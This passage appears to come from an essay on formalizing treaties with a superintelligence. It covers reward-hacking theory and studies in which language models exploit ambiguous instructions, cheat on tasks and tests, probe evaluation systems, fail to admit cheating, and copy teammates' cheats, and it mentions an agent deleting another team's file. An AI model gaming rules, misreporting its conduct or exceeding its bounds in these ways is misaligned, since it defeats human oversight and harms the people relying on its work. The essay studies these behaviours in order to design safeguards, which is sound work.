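A paragraph has no agreed formal version if even the panel would need facts that no record contains, such as what would have happened otherwise. When a paragraph contains several duties, we group it by the one that is hardest to formalize. If the text makes compliance depend on an official decision, as in "except as authorized" by the agency, we count that decision as part of the record. We also assumed that annexes would complete the definitions of chips and other hardware, as planned in the draft.

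| Group | Paragraphs | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from a record | 11 | Registering large clusters of AI chips within 120 days and updating the register every 90 days; admitting inspectors within 24 hours of the agency's call |
| Computed once a panel answers | 18 | Not splitting up clusters in order to evade the rules; not retaliating against whistleblowers who act in good faith |
| No agreed formal version | 4 | Not engaging in activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence); minimizing collateral harm in attacks on another state's AI hardware |

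A third of the paragraphs can therefore be computed from records alone, and a little over half need a panel. Only 12% have no agreed formal version, but these include the ban on superintelligence, which is the treaty's purpose. The other three paragraphs in this group concern attacks on states or companies that seem to be building a superintelligence. The draft allows such attacks only if they are "necessary and proportionate", and nobody can record whether a superintelligence would have appeared without the attack.

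Nobody can compute whether a state has violated the draft's paragraph prohibiting superintelligence. The draft's numerical limits on training partly compensate for this, because they are easier to check. But a state that found a way to build a superintelligence within those limits would violate only that paragraph.

In seven of the first group's eleven paragraphs, compliance also depends on an earlier decision by the agency's officials, such as whether to authorize a sale of chips or certify their destruction. As with a DNA synthesis machine that makes only signed sequences, a proof would show that the officials gave their approval, but not that they judged well.

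The boundaries between the groups depend partly on our choices. For example, one paragraph requires a state to report medium-sized training runs before they start, and nearly everything the state must report is exact. We put that paragraph in the second group because it also requires the state to log access to its data in a way "appropriate to the data's sensitivity". Counting each sentence separately would have put many more duties in the first group. But if the annexes never completed the definitions of hardware, most of the first group would move to the second.

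The paragraph on withdrawal is one of the harder cases. A state that leaves the treaty must first give up its "ASI-enabling assets" or make them permanently inoperable. We assumed that a panel could identify these assets. Someone who thought that identifying them required predicting how a superintelligence might be built would put the paragraph in the third group.

Drafters could also make some paragraphs formalizable by rewording them. The draft requires states to end an attack "without delay" once the threat has gone, and to announce emergency transfers of chips "as soon as practicable". A limit in hours would make either duty exact, just as standard formats allowed hundreds of HIPAA's conditions to be checked automatically. Like any fixed deadline, it would sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lenient.

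### How far the figures carry over

On the strictest measure, 20% of HIPAA's clauses and 33% of the paragraphs in MIRI's draft treaty need no further human judgement. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the HIPAA figure is an estimate for hospitals that have standardized their messages, while the treaty figure assumes records that nobody has yet kept. Still, they suggest that most provisions of even a carefully written legal text need at least some human judgement.

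Both figures are probably too high for an agreement with a superintelligence. HIPAA was written for hospital staff to apply every day, and MIRI's draft borrows from arms-control treaties that inspectors have administered for decades. Both texts mostly regulate things that leave a trace, such as messages and chips.

Much less of the sample agreement can be formalized under the same rule. Only Article 1, the cap on computing, belongs in the first group. Article 3 belongs in the second, because a panel can decide whether one item does the same job as another. Articles 4 to 6 belong in the third, because interference, harm and loss of autonomy all depend on what would have happened without the system. Article 2 also belongs there, because no record shows what a system could do after a slight modification, unless the parties accept a proxy for capability, such as a test score. Article 7 only sets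 up the panel. Four of the six substantive promises therefore have no agreed formal version, compared with four of the 33 paragraphs in MIRI's draft.

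## What a stronger party can do with the terms left out

Suppose people kept only the two articles of the sample agreement that they could check, the cap on computing and the ban on prohibited items. A system that obeyed both could still drain a town's reservoirs, because neither article covers water. Whether this agreement is worth signing depends on what the system would do in matters it doesn't cover.

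### Four goods and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several goods and a robot that pursues only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always wants more of each good;
- the goods share a limit, so more of one leaves less room for the others;
- the robot's instructions omit at least one good;
- the robot pushes its objective as high as it can.

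If the robot settles on a final state under these assumptions, every good left out of its instructions is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good in its instructions, so it would not have settled.

Suppose a system divides a town's 100 hectares among farms, homes, roads and reservoirs, and the town's well-being is the sum of the square roots of the four areas. An even split gives a well-being of 4 × √25 = 20. If the system's instructions omit the reservoirs, it gives each of the other three uses 33.3 hectares, and well-being falls to 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3. The town could survive this 13% loss.

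Well-being can instead be defined as the sum of the natural logarithms of the areas, which suits a good that nothing else can replace. The even split then gives 12.9. The total drops to 10.5 with one hectare of reservoirs left and to 1.3 with one square metre, and it falls without limit as the reservoir area approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which an incomplete objective can cause losses of any size. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns often produce the first condition. In their example, a social media company tells its ranking system to maximize advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but also cares about diverse content and the well-being of its community. Total value rises at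 first and then falls, so good early results would have been poor evidence that the objective was safe.

The model leaves out irrigation, which would give the town some protection. If the farms needed it, the system would keep enough water for the crops, though not necessarily any for people to drink.

### Terms as limits instead of goals

A treaty would set limits within which the system would pursue its own goals, rather than give it something to maximize. If those goals required none of the town's land, omitting the reservoirs would do no harm.

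Suppose the system wants land for data centres, and the agreement guarantees 20 hectares each for farms, homes and roads. The system leaves exactly 20 for each and takes the other 40, leaving no land for reservoirs. Measured by square roots, the town's well-being is 13.4. Without an agreement the system might have taken everything, so by this measure the guarantees are well worth having. Measured by logarithms, they are worth nothing, because a town with no water is no better off for having roads. Guaranteeing one hectare of reservoirs as well would raise the logarithmic total to 9.0. A rough minimum for every indispensable good therefore helps the town more than generous guarantees for all but one.

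Some limits increase the total damage. Suppose a system has 10 units of waste to dump, and the damage in each place is the square of the amount dumped there. Dumping 5 in the river and 5 in the air causes 25 + 25 = 50 units of damage. If a treaty protects only the river, the system dumps all 10 in the air and causes 100 units of damage.

Economists know this problem from employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts a standard example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers then spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Drafters who restrict something easy to count should likewise ask what the system would do instead.

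### When nobody can exploit a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how a system improves its score. They call a proxy hackable if one behaviour can score higher than another on the proxy but be worse on the true objective.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, that reward is a hackable proxy, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

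Even that proxy becomes hackable if the robot can vary its routine. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 a day, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9 a day.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a system can mix its behaviours freely, and the true values don't rank all behaviours equal, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true values do and those that rank them all equal. The proof is simplest for a system that can choose a behaviour at random and stick to it. If a proxy is unhackable, some behaviour is best on both measures and some behaviour is worst on both. Mixing these two in varying proportions gives every level in between, so any third behaviour equals one mixture in true value and one mixture in proxy score. If these mixtures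 differed, one halfway between them would beat the third behaviour on one measure and lose to it on the other. They must therefore be the same mixture, which means the two measures rank all behaviours the same way.

If a system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, other unhackable proxies can exist, such as the reward for the attic and the bedroom. But a treaty term is a proxy with only two scores, kept and broken, so it is unhackable only if the worst conduct it permits is at least as good for people as the best conduct it forbids. Article 1 falls far short of that standard, because it forbids the system to exceed the cap by one unit to cure a disease but permits it to poison a reservoir while staying under the cap.

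Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more lenient definition, which counts a system as hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than some base policy would. For a self-driving car, the base policy might be typical human driving. For a treaty, the natural base is life without the agreement. That is the right comparison for people deciding whether to sign, but it requires the kind of baseline that made harm hard to define.

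### Loopholes and cheating in present systems

These theorems describe what an optimizer could do. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what language models do when an instruction is ambiguous and one reading suits their assigned goal.

In the first experiment, the researchers told a model to keep as many objects as it could but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave just one object in 318 of 480 trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the wording, and both models gave one object even when they had 10,000. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, both always answered "more than one", so they had not misunderstood the request.

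The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on where the brackets go. In a card game, a player earned 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 otherwise. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet held a black heart with an H. It recognized that the natural reading gave 10 points, found another reading that gave 90, and claimed 90. The researchers also ran each rule with the payoffs swapped, to identify models that always read such rules the same way. Claude exploited the ambiguity more than the other two commercial models, but far less than it could have. When the rule was unambiguous, the larger models gave the required answer more than 90% of the time, even though it earned them fewer points.

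A third experiment used 36 short stories, such as one about a worker who is asked to put "some paper" in the printer. People are more careful with loopholes when the request comes from their boss, but the models showed no consistent difference.

These results show that a system can understand a request perfectly and still choose the reading that suits it. They also support formalization, because the same models mostly obeyed the rules that had only one reading. However, all these models are much weaker than today's, and the researchers gave them the conflicting goal, so the results do not show that a model would acquire such a goal by itself.

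The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

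OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But if the lowest rate carried over to real work, a system would still cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

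People also cannot rely on a system to report its own cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested for cheating in hacking exercises attempted it, and that they did not reliably admit it when asked. The models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

An incomplete list of prohibitions can prevent most misconduct while changing the form of the rest. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models three versions of the instructions for 23 hacking exercises. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test.

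A formal agreement might encourage cheating, because it reveals which checks a system has to pass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If a superintelligence runs as many copies, one loophole could therefore spread quickly, and catching the first copy to use it might not stop the others.

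### How human contracts cope with gaps

People often make incomplete agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Drafters can't think of every event, and covering even the ones they do think of takes time. There are also some events that a court can't verify.

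Such contracts work because the written text is only part of the agreement. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. In effect, courts and social norms add an implied term about vases to the contract. Many legal systems also require the parties to act in good faith, which rules out some readings that the words alone would allow.

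Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that aligning AI with human values will require something similar. An AI would learn to predict what a community would condemn, and would treat that condemnation as a penalty. They don't want designers to build in a fixed set of values, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. For example, people wouldn't care about the vase if the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment.

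There is a good case for relying on implied terms in an agreement with a superintelligence. Courts and norms, like a human panel, can cover situations that no drafter foresaw, and a superintelligence would be far better than any person at working out what people expected of it.

But Choi and colleagues' models also knew what the user expected, and knowing it didn't change what some of them did. The worker avoids the vase partly because she would suffer for breaking it. A court could fine a system that owned property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, and people could refuse to trade with it. Neither penalty would deter a system that could ignore the court and no longer needed the trade. Nobody knows how to verify that such a system would feel anything like shame.

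The court would also have to withstand the system's arguments. If the system drained the reservoirs and people sued, it could make a standard legal argument that an agreement which names farms, homes and roads as protected must have left out reservoirs deliberately. The more carefully the drafters listed what they could formalize, the stronger this argument becomes. A second AI could argue the other side, but that helps only if it is honestly trying to win and is not hopelessly outmatched.

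Drafters could reduce the advantage of the better arguer by requiring the court to resolve every doubt against the system, much as courts interpret ambiguous contract wording against the party that drafted it. The system would then have to show that no other reading was possible, which is much harder than making its own reading sound plausible. But people could invent doubts to escape their own obligations, and a system that expected this would have less reason to sign.

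On balance, courts and norms are a reasonable way to deal with omissions that cause slow, reversible damage, because a mistaken ruling can be corrected, but they are a poor defence against a single irreversible act.

### Remedies for missing terms

Drafters can't list everything they have left out, but they can limit what an omission costs. Most of the available remedies have an exact core:

| Remedy | Condition that a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
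|---|---|---|
| Cap on total resources | The system uses at most 30 of the 100 hectares | What counts as using land |
| Duty to ask | Every action of an unlisted kind has a signed approval with an earlier date | What kind of action it is, and whether to approve it |
| Expiry | The system takes no action after the end date without a signed renewal | Whether to renew, and on what terms |
| Limit on speed | No measured quantity changes by more than 1% a month | Which quantities to measure |
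| Doubts count against the system | None | Whether the wording leaves a doubt |

A cap on total resources protects even goods that nobody thought to mention. If the system may use only 30 hectares for any purpose, people can divide the other 70 evenly among the four uses. Well-being is then 16.7 by square roots and 11.4 by logarithms, which is better on both measures than under the three separate guarantees. The cap should be well below the level at which the drafters expect trouble, because their estimate may be wrong and better technology will let the system do more with the same resources. However, a lower cap also means that the system will do less useful work. No cap on resources prevents harm that needs few of them, such as poisoning a reservoir from the system's own land.

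A duty to ask could prevent that, provided the system classified the action honestly. It puts the burden on the system, as a rule requiring proof of safety would, but it accepts a person's approval in place of a proof. A monitor can enforce it, because an unapproved action is a violation as soon as it begins. The system could still flood the panel with questions, or ask one so broad ("May we manage the water supply?") that approval would cover almost anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A panel that understood only what the system told it would have formal authority but not real authority.

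They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask might be evidence of its intentions. A system loses more by being overruled if its goals differ from people's, so one with bad intentions has more reason to avoid asking. Counting its questions would not be enough to judge its intentions, because such a system could choose to ask only when it didn't mind the answer.

Expiry limits how long a loophole can last, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows when regular revision is enough. At each revision, people should list the goods they most want more of. Suppose there are 40 hectares of farms, 30 of homes, 20 of roads and 10 of reservoirs, and each is valued by the logarithm of its area. An extra hectare of reservoirs is then worth about four times as much as an extra hectare of farms. The list should therefore include reservoirs and can safely omit farms for now, but it has to change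 once the reservoirs have grown.

The method works if the system wastes nothing, doesn't obstruct the revisions, and changes the world only a little between them. A system that works twice as fast therefore needs revisions twice as often. If the system might destroy an omitted good for a negligible gain elsewhere, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

A revision is also a negotiation, and the old agreement determines each side's bargaining position. Suppose the system has run the waterworks for ten years and nobody in the town remembers how. When the agreement expires, the system can demand almost anything for renewing it. It might also have withheld information that would have led people to ask for different terms. The drafters could reduce the town's dependence by requiring human crews to run the waterworks without the system for one week every year. The town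 could check compliance against a log of who operated the controls, and it would learn before the agreement expired whether it could manage alone.
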